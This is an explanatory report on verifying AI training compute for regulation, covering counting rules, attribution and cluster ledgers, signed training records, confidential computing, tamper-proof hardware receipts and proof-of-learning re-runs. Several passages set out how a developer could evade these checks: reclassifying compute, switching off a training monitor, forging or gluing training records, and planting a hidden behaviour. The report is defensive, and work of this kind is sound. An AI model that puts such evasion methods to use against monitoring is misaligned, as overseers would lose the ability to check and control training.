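A chip's peak speed depends on the format of the numbers it processes. It can typically perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer that trained in 8-bit but calculated its total from the 16-bit peak would report half the true figure. This is harder to check when two jobs run on one chip at the same time because, as Erben and colleagues note, current tools cannot measure the utilisation of each. They recommend assuming the faster format when the jobs' formats differ, although this may overstate the total.

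### Comparing the two estimates

The two methods use different records. Chip counts and hours come from cluster logs or cloud bills, while parameters and tokens come from the model's design and training data. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both figures, so that a developer understating its compute would have to falsify both sets of records consistently.

Even honest estimates differ. Across 23 pairs of estimates, the average gap was a factor of about 1.4, and earlier research that the study cites found gaps of up to a factor of two. The study treats a gap as evidence of non-compliance only when it is implausibly large, such as a factor of more than ten.

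Suppose the developer recorded all of Run C under Run A. Run A's chip-hours would rise from 12.0 to 14.6 million, increasing its hardware-based estimate by 22%. A verifier who compared that with the parameter-based estimate would see nothing unusual. The comparison can catch a developer who grossly understates a model's compute, but it can't establish that all the chip-hours recorded for a model were used for that model.

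Both figures also come from the developer, which could invent a matching pair. Erben and colleagues suggest making another estimate from the electricity used during training. They also suggest comparing a model's test scores with its reported compute and investigating models that do surprisingly well. But a developer with better methods or data would also get surprisingly good scores, so the scores alone wouldn't prove that the developer had underreported its compute.

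The choice of average can determine whether a run near a threshold exceeds it. The main text of the study combines the two estimates with a geometric mean, while its annex specifies a harmonic mean. If the parameter-based estimate for a run were 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware-based estimate were twice that, the geometric mean would be 1.02 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold, and the harmonic mean would be 9.6 × 10^24, just below it.

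The European Commission lets a provider choose either of two methods rather than requiring both. The provider must document its assumptions, and the result must be accurate to within 30% in its best judgement. An estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore be acceptable for a model that used 1.2 × 10^25. The provider is not allowed to pick the lower number deliberately, but a regulator would find it hard to prove that it had.

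### Which computation counts

These choices have become more important because developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*.

The table below compares four sets of rules. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* gives the view of an industry body whose members include large AI developers. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes counting computation much more broadly, to support a cap of 10^27 FLOP on training.

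| Computation | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues, annex | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed experiments and discarded branches | Don't count | Discarded branches don't count | Don't count | Don't count if a person rejected them |
| Repeated operations | Don't count | Don't count | No explicit rule | Count, on a literal reading |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts unless the data are public | No rule | Doesn't count if other models could use the data | Counts |
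| Training a teacher model | Doesn't count | No rule | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Training weights that the model reuses | Counts | Counts if the developer trains the combined model further | Counts, but a shared base counts only once | Counts |
| Evaluations | Don't count | No rule | Don't count | No specific rule |

All four leave out at least some failed work. The European Commission reasons that an exploratory experiment improves the final model only through what people learn from it. That makes sense if the total is meant to predict what a model can do, but less sense for a safety procedure that should cover dangerous work while it is under way, since a failed run may be as dangerous as a successful one.

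The two European documents treat synthetic data differently. The AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, and the European Commission follows it. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100. Publicly available synthetic data are exempt because a developer may be unable to tell them apart from other public text. Erben and colleagues would exempt all reusable synthetic data, because it serves the same purpose as text written by people and because a company that buys such data should get the same result as one that generates its own. In the example, the two approaches differ by 1.0 million chip-hours, or 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If Run B used the data, the Commission's method would raise its model's total to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

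Whether a teacher model's training counts makes a bigger difference. Suppose the developer trains a new student from scratch with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, using Run B's model as the teacher. The European Commission would count the student's own training and any private data that the teacher wrote for it, but not the teacher's training. The student could therefore stay below 10^25 FLOP even though its teacher took 2.4 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues also leave out the teacher's training, arguing that nobody knows how to measure how much of it benefits the student. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, whatever the student's total compute. Later amendments brought the act closer to SB 53, which has no specific rule on teachers or synthetic data.

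When developers combine existing models, the computation charged to the result can differ by a factor of ten depending on the counting rule. If ten models, each trained separately with 10^25 FLOP, become the parts of one mixture of experts, the European Commission would count all of their training, for a total of 10^26 FLOP. In their main text, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest model's training, because the combination probably won't be ten times as capable, but they concede that developers could use this rule to hide computation. For merged models, where the developer blends several sets of weights into one, they do add up the computation used to train each model separately.

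Erben and colleagues advise against exempting training meant to make a model safer, even though an exemption would remove one reason for developers to skimp on it. They argue that safety training and capability training are hard to tell apart, and that some safety techniques make models more capable. In the example, a developer could call Run B safety training, since reinforcement learning often teaches a model both to complete tasks and to refuse harmful ones. The European Commission exempts only purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. If the developer later trained the model on transcripts from those tests, the work would no longer be purely diagnostic.

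The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposes that if several variants of one base model exceed a threshold, the developer should report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months. This would avoid dozens of near-identical reports. But "best" refers mainly to performance, so a less capable variant could go unreported even if the developer didn't monitor its training.

### Tracing all of a model's ancestors

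Aguirre replaces the list of activities with a general test. A computation belongs to a model's output if changing its result could have changed the output. Aguirre calls the set of these computations a compute causal graph, and the part that produced the model is its training compute. The developer must assume a connection unless there is clear reason to believe there was none. The test is recursive, so if another model wrote some of the training data, the count includes that model's training and the training of any model that wrote data for it.

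On this basis, the distilled student's total becomes 8 × 10^24 plus the teacher's 2.4 × 10^25, or 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, before adding the computation used to generate the teacher's answers.

A recursive count must not include the same ancestor twice. For a model M, the rule is:

compute charged to M = the sum of the computation in every distinct run in M's lineage, including M's own

In a family like Beam's, a base model takes 12.0 million chip-hours, two specialists built on it take another 1.0 million each, and a student that starts from the base and learns from both specialists takes 0.5 million. The student's total is 12.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 14.5 million. If the developer instead added the specialists' full totals (13.0 million each) to the 12.5 million for the base and the student's own run, it would get 38.5 million, because it would count the base three times. To avoid this, a developer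 needs an identifier for each run as well as a total for each model.

The main difficulty is deciding how far back to trace a model's inputs. Public text now contains so much model output that a strict count could link a new model to almost every widely used model of the past few years. Aguirre stops wherever a person has made a significant change to the input, but developers could then have somebody lightly edit a dataset and treat it as human work. The exemption for trials rejected by human judgement has the same weakness, because a person could approve a choice that software had already made. A fixed cutoff date, with no charge for material that provably existed before it, would be easier to check, but newer public text would still raise the same problem.

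A full causal count is probably impractical for the open internet, but it is much more realistic for the teacher models and datasets a developer chose, because the developer knows what they are and can ask their suppliers for figures.

### Two ledgers

Attribution means working out what went into a model, and reconciliation means checking whether the declared uses of a cluster add up to its capacity. They need separate ledgers because the chip-hours used to train a shared checkpoint belong in the history of every model that descends from it, but should be counted only once against the cluster's capacity.

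Suppose that Run C's experiments also started from Run A's checkpoint and produced one model, and that the synthetic data went into Run B. The entries, in millions of chip-hours, would be as follows.

| Computation | Charged to Run B's model | Charged to Run C's model | Used on the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Run B | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Run C | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Synthetic data generation | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
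| Idle time | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Unexplained | unknown | unknown | 0.6 |
| Total | 18.0 | 14.6 | 21.6 |

The two models' totals add up to 32.6 million chip-hours, more than the 21.6 million the cluster could supply, because Run A correctly appears in both. A verifier who compared this sum with the cluster's capacity might accuse an honest developer of hiding a second cluster. The same mistake would help a dishonest developer, because with a sum so far above capacity, the verifier wouldn't notice that 0.6 million chip-hours were unexplained.

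The opposite mistake is to count each chip-hour only once in the attribution ledger, for example by dividing Run A equally among its descendants. With twenty descendants, each would receive 0.6 million of Run A's 12.0 million chip-hours. The total for Run B's model would fall to 6.6 million, or 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. The developer could achieve this by running small fine-tuning jobs on Run A's checkpoint, without changing Run B's model.

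Exemptions apply only to the attribution ledger. A developer need not charge a failed experiment to a released model, but the experiment still used chips, so the cluster's accounts must include it. If the developer left Run C out of those accounts because its experiments had failed, the unexplained amount would grow from 0.6 to 3.2 million chip-hours, and the verifier could not distinguish Run C from secret training. Likewise, a developer may subtract repeated operations from a model's FLOP but must keep their chip-hours in the cluster's total.

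The ledgers also cover different periods. If the developer fine-tunes Run B's model next year on another cluster, the new model's attribution entry will include this year's 18.0 million chip-hours, but the other cluster's accounts should include only the fine-tuning.

Aguirre's proposals include both kinds of record. The causal graph gives the total for each model, and a separate proposal would require the custodians of large clusters to report all the computation performed on their hardware. A regulator needs the model totals to decide which duties apply, and the cluster totals to look for unreported models.

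### Reclassifying work to lower the total

A developer close to a threshold could stay under it by describing some of its computation as exempt. Some of the boundaries between counted and exempt computation are easy to exploit. For example, the European Commission counts discarded samples from a successful round of data generation, but not failed experiments whose results the developer discards. A developer that generated ten datasets and kept one might present the other nine as failed experiments.

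Erben and colleagues respond with a rule that counts computation by default. Computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state, whatever the developer calls it. Labelling Run B as safety training or its attempts as synthetic data would not change whether they count.

The same study weakens this rule for convenience. Unless the regulator asked, developers would not have to track in detail any techniques that together made up less than 20% of the total. For Runs A and B, that is up to 3.4 million chip-hours, more than all of Run C. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%, or 0.85 million chip-hours here. A verifier can limit the damage by requiring the omitted work to appear under its own heading in the cluster's ledger, where an unusually large entry would stand out.

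A developer can lower a model's compute total by reusing an earlier model, even if it reports everything accurately. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that distillation and related methods can reduce training compute by up to a factor of ten. They recommend that regulators account for this reduction, so a student model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP might be treated as if it had used up to 2 × 10^25. This would be simpler than tracing every teacher model, but crude, because the actual reduction varies and, as they acknowledge, the estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure it.

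One proposal, written for a US executive order that is no longer in force, would count fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute. Run B took 42% as many chip-hours as Run A, so it would count. But a developer could split a long fine-tuning job into several stages of 10% each to stay under the limit. To prevent this, the regulator would have to apply the limit to all the stages together. SB 53 avoids the problem by including all fine-tuning from the start.

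Companies can similarly split a project between legal entities. One company could pretrain a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and pass the checkpoint to a sister company, which would use another 9 × 10^24 to train it further. Each could claim to have stayed below the EU threshold. The European Commission prevents this by requiring the second company to count the computation used to produce the weights it received, which brings its total to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Work that a contractor does on a provider's behalf also counts as development of the provider's model. Erben and colleagues add that a company continuing another's training should notify the regulator as soon as it is reasonably certain that the combined total will pass the threshold.

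One sister company could still train a large teacher, and another could buy the teacher's answers and train a student on them. Under the Commission's rules, the second company would have to count the compute used to generate those answers if they were private, but not the compute used to train the teacher. A regulator could close this gap by treating companies under common control as a single developer and adding the compute used to train any teacher within the group to the student's total. SB 53 already combines a developer with its affiliates when it measures revenue.

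The last way a developer might try to lower a model's compute total is to publish part of the work and then reuse it as a public resource. This does not work for weights under the Commission's rules, because the compute used to train reused weights counts even if anyone can download them. If Run A's developer published the checkpoint and then started Run B from the public copy, the total would still be 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that builds on somebody else's open model can often estimate that model's compute from its published parameter and token counts.

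Synthetic data are more vulnerable because the Commission exempts publicly accessible data. The example developer could post its synthetic dataset online before starting Run B and remove 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP from the model's total. Erben and colleagues' test would prevent this for data that depend on the model's current state, such as the attempts in Run B, because publishing them doesn't change how they were generated. For other data, the regulator could limit the exemption to datasets that neither the developer nor its affiliates and contractors had generated. Enforcing that limit would require records from the time the data were made, because a regulator can rarely tell from text on a public website which model wrote it or who paid for the computation.

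## Signed records that tie a checkpoint to the run that made it

A developer that can edit its own logs can mark Run C as monitored after the run finishes, and the change would not show in either ledger. Cryptographic records make such edits detectable. They can also tie a checkpoint to a particular job and its inputs, so a verifier who never saw the job can check the connection later.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

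A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a secret dataset today and show the dataset next year to an auditor, who can confirm that it is the same one. For large datasets, software splits the data into pieces, hashes each piece, and combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains, called the Merkle root, which changes if any piece changes.

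An attestation is a digitally signed statement about a job. The signer uses a private key, which they keep secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signer signed exactly that text. The signature doesn't prove when it was made, so a developer could write a record today and date it last March.

The operator of an append-only log regularly publishes a hash that depends on every entry so far. The operator can therefore add entries but can't alter old ones unnoticed, and each record must have existed by the time the next hash was published. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, finds that research on AI record-keeping has shifted from editable logs to hashes and append-only records, which make undocumented changes detectable.

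### A record for Run B

Suppose the developer submits Run B to the cluster's platform, the software that accepts jobs and runs them.

1. Before the job starts, the platform hashes Run A's checkpoint, the training data, the code and the settings.
2. The platform runs the job in isolation from other jobs and logs the chips, the hours and the software versions.
3. When the job ends, the platform hashes the new checkpoint.
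4. The platform puts all the hashes into one record and signs it.
5. Later, a verifier hashes the released checkpoint, looks for that hash in the record and checks the signature.

The record might contain the following entries, with hashes shortened to four characters.

| Field | Entry for Run B | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Final checkpoint of Run A, 9f3a | Platform |
| Data | Task set, 41c7; synthetic data, d20b | Platform |
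| Code and settings | 77e0 | Platform |
| Software environment | b815 | Platform |
| Hardware | List of chips; 5.0 million chip-hours | Platform |
| Attempts produced | Merkle root 5d81 | Platform |
| Final checkpoint | c46f | Platform |
| Safety procedure | Monitoring of every attempt, procedure version 3 | Auditor |
| Attempts monitored | Merkle root 5d81 | Auditor |
| Basis for confirmation | Auditor's own copy of the monitor's log | Auditor |

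Hash 9f3a also appears as the output in Run A's record, which links the two runs. If Run C started from the same checkpoint, its record would contain 9f3a too. Runs that share chips can still be told apart because each record covers one job.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes six groups of training claims: data, code, software environment, training settings, hardware and details of the run. None covers a safety procedure during training, so the last three rows are additions. The two Merkle roots match only if the monitor examined the same attempts, in the same order, as the run produced. If the developer had switched off the monitor for a fifth of the run, the roots would differ. Running the monitor on old attempts would no longer hide the gap, because old attempts have different hashes. But anyone can hash an attempt without examining it, so the auditor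 has to control the monitor or at least its log.

Run B has one parent checkpoint, so its record is simple. A student model like Beam, which has two specialist teacher models, needs entries for all of its ancestors. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the main software frameworks for attestations assume a single parent and a repeatable process, and omit decisions such as what test score a checkpoint had to reach before release.

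### Systems that produce such records

An AI bill of materials is an inventory of the datasets, code, settings and base models that went into a model. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) found that the two leading standard formats for these inventories, SPDX and CycloneDX, do not cryptographically link components such as datasets and weights to the information about them. Model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models, rely on self-reporting. In the TAIBOM design, the developer signs each dataset, code package, configuration and set of weights, and links them to one another.

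Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (*AIBoMGen*, 2026) built a platform that writes and signs the inventory while it trains the model, in much the same steps as for Run B. On one consumer graphics card, producing a record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, whether the training took 13 seconds or 231. Frontier models have far larger files, but producing a record should still add little time. A checkpoint with 200 billion parameters at two bytes each is 400 gigabytes, so hashing it at 1 gigabyte per second would take about seven minutes.

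A bigger obstacle for frontier developers is that AIBoMGen's users can't run their own code. They upload data, a model and settings, and the platform applies one of a few approved workflows for simple prediction tasks. Vandendriessche and colleagues imposed this restriction because a user who could run any code could also falsify the record. A company that rewrites its training software every week would need someone to vet each version, or another way to protect the record from the code. The prototype also signs everything with a single key, so anyone who stole it could produce a valid record for any model.

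Tan and colleagues propose using records to decide which files may enter a training or deployment system. Their "promotion gate" checks the signatures, scans the files for malicious code, and then allows, quarantines or blocks them. On the example cluster, the gate could block Run B from starting until Run A's checkpoint had a valid record, so the developer would discover a gap in the lineage before using 5.0 million chip-hours. The paper includes a plan for testing the gate but no results, so the gate's delays and false-alarm rate are unknown.

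*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a much simpler registry that is already in use. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute built it while adapting the DeepSeek-V4 models to planning and scheduling problems. Each of five stages, from continued pretraining to evaluation, writes a manifest when it finishes. One copy stays with the stage's output and another goes to the central registry, which grades the evidence for each link between stages. An "exact manifest" link means the later stage read the earlier stage's manifest. A "path match" means only that one run loaded its checkpoint from the location where another had saved one, and somebody could have overwritten the file in between.

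The institute's description mentions neither hashes nor signatures, and staff can register old runs. That is reasonable for engineers who want to know why a test score fell, because they have no motive to deceive themselves. A verifier would need stronger evidence but could still use the grades. A developer could then report a well-documented Run B and a poorly documented teacher model without presenting both as equally certain.

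### Confidential computing

A verifier can't confirm a bill of materials by retraining the model. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) explains that the same code and data can produce different weights each time, and that retraining a large model costs too much. The evidence has to come from the original run, so it matters who controls the machine. The paper's prototype, AICert, used a security chip present in most servers to sign hashes of the machine's software, the training inputs and the resulting weights. It covered only fine-tuning, and no third party had audited it.

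Newer processors can also isolate the job in a trusted execution environment, where the hardware encrypts the job's memory with keys that the machine's operator does not have. Neither the operator nor another customer on the same machine can use ordinary software to read or alter the job. Using such environments to protect data and models during processing is called confidential computing. The processor also signs a hash of the software loaded at the start, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for.

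*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a training record signed in two stages. Hardware keys sign a record of the initial software and a temporary session key, and the session key signs any code or data that the job loads later. An auditor can compare the developer's detailed logs with these signatures. If the developer wants to keep the logs private, a program inside the protected environment could check them and sign only the conclusion. On a shared cluster, one customer could prove something about its own job without exposing anyone else's.

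The protection slows jobs down. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs with and without it on an eight-chip server. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field. Training took 10–13% longer because the chips had to encrypt their traffic to one another, while well-configured inference took only 1–3% longer. If 80% of Run B's chip-hours went to producing attempts, which is inference, these rates would add 0.14–0.25 million chip-hours to its 5.0 million.

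That estimate assumes the rates hold for a whole cluster. Run B would span 1,250 such servers if it used all 10,000 chips, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers or how long attestation takes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that workload attestation still needs research before regulators can rely on it, mainly because frontier runs are so large. Confidential mode also disables Nvidia's detailed profiling tools to stop them leaking protected data. A verifier who wanted to use those tools to measure utilisation, and then calculate a run's FLOP from it, would need another method.

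Physical access is a more basic weakness. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that manufacturers have traded resistance to physical attacks for speed, so customers must trust the cloud provider to guard the machines. That may be acceptable to a hospital renting a server, but in a compliance check, the developer under suspicion may own the building and have physical access to the machines. Petrie and Aarne think this level of protection may be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a large effort to attack its own hardware, but they are less confident about states.

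### Receipts from tamper-proof hardware

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a design for that harder case. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor that could observe the data and instructions going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the key that signs receipts.

A receipt would describe which data a chip processed and how. The processors could combine many detailed receipts into one broader claim. For the model from Runs A and B, which took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the final receipt might confirm only that the total was below 3 × 10^25 FLOP, keeping the exact figure secret.

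Keeping every detail would be impractical. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that a log of all operations would grow by 10 kilobytes per second for each chip, or 180 terabytes over Run B's 5.0 million chip-hours. For a claim about total FLOP, each chip can instead pass on a list of every contributing chip and how much work it did, which would be about 30 megabytes for a million chips. A running total would be even shorter, but it would count shared work twice, just as adding the full totals of two specialists would count their base model twice.

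A developer might try to break this chain by saving the result of one run and loading it into another as ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest logging a hash of all outside data and requiring an auditor to vouch for its origin. Alternatively, the system could accept only data whose hash was logged several months earlier. With a three-month delay and a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run, a developer that kept restarting from its own checkpoints would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP.

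Receipts could also support claims about what a developer did not do. The developer would provide receipts for all its workloads to show that none contributed to a forbidden run and that together they account for the hardware's full capacity. To prove that nobody did unmonitored reinforcement learning on the example cluster, the developer would need receipts showing that the monitor covered Run B, that Runs A and C and the data generation involved no reinforcement learning, and that the idle chips really were idle. Even then, the proof would fail because the developer has no receipts for the 0.6 million unexplained chip-hours. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a more modest claim. A data centre's owner who has verifiable records of nearly all its significant workloads can show that no significant violation took place there, but cannot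 rule out violations elsewhere.

Regulators could not use such receipts soon. Petrie and Aarne estimated that chips with the mechanism built in would displace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work on them. Replacing the network cards in existing servers might be faster, since data from other machines passes through them, but the new cards would be easier to tamper with.

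### False claims with valid signatures

A valid record could show that a monitor examined every attempt in Run B, but not that the monitor would have recognised an attack. AIBoMGen accepts poisoned training data if it is in the right format, and Safronov and colleagues warn that "trusted" does not mean "secure". But if the record includes a hash of the monitor's code and settings, an auditor can later test exactly the same monitor on attempts known to be harmful, which can make poor monitoring easier to discover.

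The developer could also sign two different records for Run B, perhaps one for the regulator that names a screened dataset and one for a customer that names another dataset. If the regulator and the customer accept only records from a shared append-only log, they can check it for a second entry for the same run. The log needs to contain only a run identifier and a hash of each record, so the details can stay confidential. The log's operator might still show different versions to different people, so users should compare the latest published hash each of them sees.

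A platform's signature also proves little if the platform is compromised. Cesarano and Monperrus cite an attack in early 2026 on LiteLLM, a software package that many AI applications use. The attackers took over part of its build system and released a version that stole passwords and keys. Such a release can carry valid signatures because it comes from the legitimate build system. A dishonest cluster operator could misuse its own platform in the same way.

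As with sales of chip time, independent signers make the record harder to falsify, because the developer needs an accomplice for each false entry. Each signer must have its own evidence, though, because an auditor who signs whatever summary the developer sends adds no new information.

The timing of the entries also matters, because a developer could train on unscreened data, screen a copy afterwards and name the copy in the record. To prevent this, *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends entering the hashes of training datasets in an append-only log before training begins. The platform must then check that the job loads the same data. In reinforcement learning, the attempts can't be logged before training because they don't exist until the run is under way. *SciCheck* (2026) combines a training task fixed in advance with a hash of the checkpoint after every pass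 through the data. For Run B, the developer could log the tasks, code and monitor settings at the start and add the attempts in batches as the run produced them. A verifier could also re-run parts of the job from the intermediate checkpoints.

If every job needs a log entry before it can start, the verifier can look for entries with no final record and ask what happened to those jobs. But a job run outside the platform leaves no entry. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that trusted execution makes records harder to falsify but doesn't stop a developer from running other software on the same chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, write that a developer can report selectively if the verifier doesn't know which devices belong to the cluster. The verifier therefore needs a complete list of the chips, from someone other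 than the developer, to work out how many chip-hours have no record.

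## Re-running samples to check that a declared run took place

A signed record is hard to trust when the developer owns the platform that signs it. The verifier can get more direct evidence by repeating some of the training. Repeating all of Run A would take another 12.0 million chip-hours. Researchers have proposed repeating only a random sample of short segments and comparing the results with the developer's checkpoints.

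### How a re-run works

During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. Each checkpoint must contain the optimiser state (running averages of past adjustments, which affect the next ones) as well as the weights, because training can't continue exactly as before without it. The developer also records which batches of data it used between checkpoints, and enters hashes of the checkpoints and these records in an append-only log.

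The verifier then picks segments at random. For each one, the developer hands over the starting checkpoint, the batches and the code, and the verifier checks them against the hashes. The verifier trains from the starting checkpoint for the same number of steps and compares the resulting weights with the ones the developer recorded.

The developer won't want to give its weights and data to a regulator, who in turn won't want to rely on the developer's machines. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes running the checks on a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both parties trust and that has no connection to outside networks. The developer would reveal its files only inside that cluster, and the regulator would learn only whether the checks had succeeded.

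Even honest results rarely match exactly, so the verifier needs a measure of error. *SciCheck* divides the mismatch by the distance the weights moved during the re-run:

error = distance(re-run end, recorded end) ÷ distance(re-run end, start)

A segment run as declared has an error close to 0. If the developer skipped the segment and recorded the same checkpoint at both ends, the error is exactly 1. The verifier accepts any segment whose error is below a chosen tolerance.

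### How many segments to check

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a fraction f of the segments is false, each check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a genuine segment. The forger escapes only if all k checks land on genuine segments, which has a probability of (1 − f)^k. If 1% of segments are false, 300 checks find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

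The number of checks doesn't depend on the length of the run. If Run A consists of 10,000 segments of 1,200 chip-hours each, 300 checks take 360,000 chip-hours, or 3% of the run's compute. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would need 15 days to do them. Dividing the run into 100,000 shorter segments would reduce the compute for checking to 0.3% of the run's total, but the developer would have to save ten times as many checkpoints. For a model with 400 gigabytes of weights, the checkpoints would take up 40 petabytes instead of 4, not counting the optimiser state.

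*SciCheck* draws segments to check after each pass through the data, so that the developer can delete the others. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in its tests. But the formula assumes that the developer can't see any of the draws before committing to the whole run. If the verifier announces a fixed number of draws as training proceeds, the developer will know when the last one has happened and can fake the rest of the run without being caught. The paper suggests deciding on each segment independently, with the same small probability, so that the developer learns nothing about later draws from earlier ones.

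The formula also assumes that every false segment fails its re-run. In one of *SciCheck*'s tests, a forger stopped training after 35 of a segment's 50 steps. The verifier drew that segment, but it passed because its error of 0.58 was within the tolerance of 0.65.

Sampling works well against widespread cheating but poorly against a single false segment. A developer that tampered with one of Run A's 10,000 segments, perhaps to plant a hidden behaviour, would have a 97% chance of escaping 300 checks. Baker and colleagues describe a related trick, gluing, in which a developer presents parts of different runs as one continuous run. Almost every segment then replays correctly. If only two of the 10,000 segments contain false joins, 300 checks find one about 6% of the time. The verifier can respond with a low-compute test on every segment. Hashes can confirm that each segment starts where the previous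 one ended, which forces the forger to include a segment that starts in one run and ends in another. An unusually large change in the weights may expose that segment.

### From stolen models to compliance checks

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced this kind of check in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) for other purposes. They wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove who had trained it, and a company that distributes training across strangers' computers to be able to check the work done on them. They assumed that a thief would have the final weights and the dataset but wouldn't know the random choices made during training. They argued that reconstructing the run backwards from the final weights would take at least as much work as training. To limit the computation needed for checking, their verifier re-runs only the segments with the largest changes in the weights.

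A forger, though, only needs a record that passes, not a reconstruction of the original run. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) showed that a forger could fabricate one with less computation than honest training takes. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) reviewed the known forgeries and identified a trade-off between saving computation and verifying accurately. The original selection rule is also predictable, so a forger can concentrate on segments with small changes. Random selection removes that advantage but doesn't help if every segment of a fabricated record passes.

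*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes a way to replace some data points with others while keeping the weight updates almost identical. More than one training record can therefore be valid for the same checkpoint, and a record that replays correctly may list data that the developer never used.

These weaknesses matter more in a compliance check, where the developer itself may be the forger. Shavit points out that the developer knows the run's true history and might spend more than the original training cost to hide a violation. A check that only makes forgery as expensive as training could deter a thief but not a developer with a valuable model to protect.

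Shavit's design therefore starts with evidence from the chips. At random moments, firmware (software built into the hardware) briefly pauses a chip and saves a hash of the part of the model in its memory. The timing has to be random, or the developer could load harmless weights just before each snapshot. Inspectors later examine a sample of chips, and the developer must supply a training transcript that explains each snapshot by giving the data, settings and checkpoints of the run it came from. Re-running segments of the training then tests whether the transcript is genuine.

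The number of inspections needed depends on the size of the run and how many chips the developer has. Shavit calculates that a verifier would need to inspect about 770 chips a year at a company with 100,000 Nvidia H100s, if each chip saved a snapshot every ten days on average. Those inspections would give the verifier a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days if it used twice a threshold of roughly 10^25 FLOP. Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip could tamper with the firmware's records, but most such attacks leave visible damage that an inspector could find.

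Shavit also suggests ways to make false transcripts harder to construct. The developer could be required to generate its starting weights from a short random seed, which would prevent it from presenting the second half of a long run as a new run. A run that legitimately starts from an existing checkpoint, as Run B does, would need a valid record for that checkpoint. The developer could also be required to commit to its data and settings before training, when it doesn't yet know which weights it would need to explain. Verifiers could keep some of their tests secret, so a forger couldn't be sure of passing. Shavit leaves a provably secure version as an open problem.

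### Ruling out false explanations

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into faithfulness and uniqueness. Faithfulness means that the declared job produces the declared result. Uniqueness means that nobody could in practice have produced such a declaration without running the job. Re-running segments tests faithfulness, and they propose additional constraints for uniqueness.

| Constraint on the record | Forgery it makes harder |
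|---|---|
| The starting weights and the order of the data are verifiably random | Choosing a start or an order that leads to the desired weights |
| The weights never change abruptly | Gluing different runs together |
| Intermediate calculations match, as well as the final weights | Reaching similar weights by a different calculation |
| The developer committed to its results at specific times | Inventing results afterwards |
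| The code has the normal structure of a training program | Copying in weights from elsewhere |
| The developer has little computation unaccounted for | Any forgery that needs a lot of extra computation |

The constraint on code addresses an attack that simple re-running would miss. A developer could hide the expected weights inside the "training data" and submit a program that copies them out. Each re-run would produce the expected weights, although no training had taken place. To prevent this, the verifier could separate the program into its normal parts, restrict what each part can access, and calculate the weight adjustments with its own trusted code.

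The limit on spare computation partly addresses Shavit's worry about a developer with money to spend. In the example cluster, the developer could have used the 0.6 million unexplained chip-hours to create a false record for Run A. If the developer could account for those hours, only a forgery that took very little computation would still be possible on that cluster.

Baker and colleagues consider randomising the data order a powerful defence because it defeats any attack that depends on a carefully arranged sequence. But researchers have done only limited tests of these constraints, and nobody knows which combination would be enough. The published forgeries are a good reason not to treat a successful replay as conclusive on its own.

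### Why identical jobs give different results

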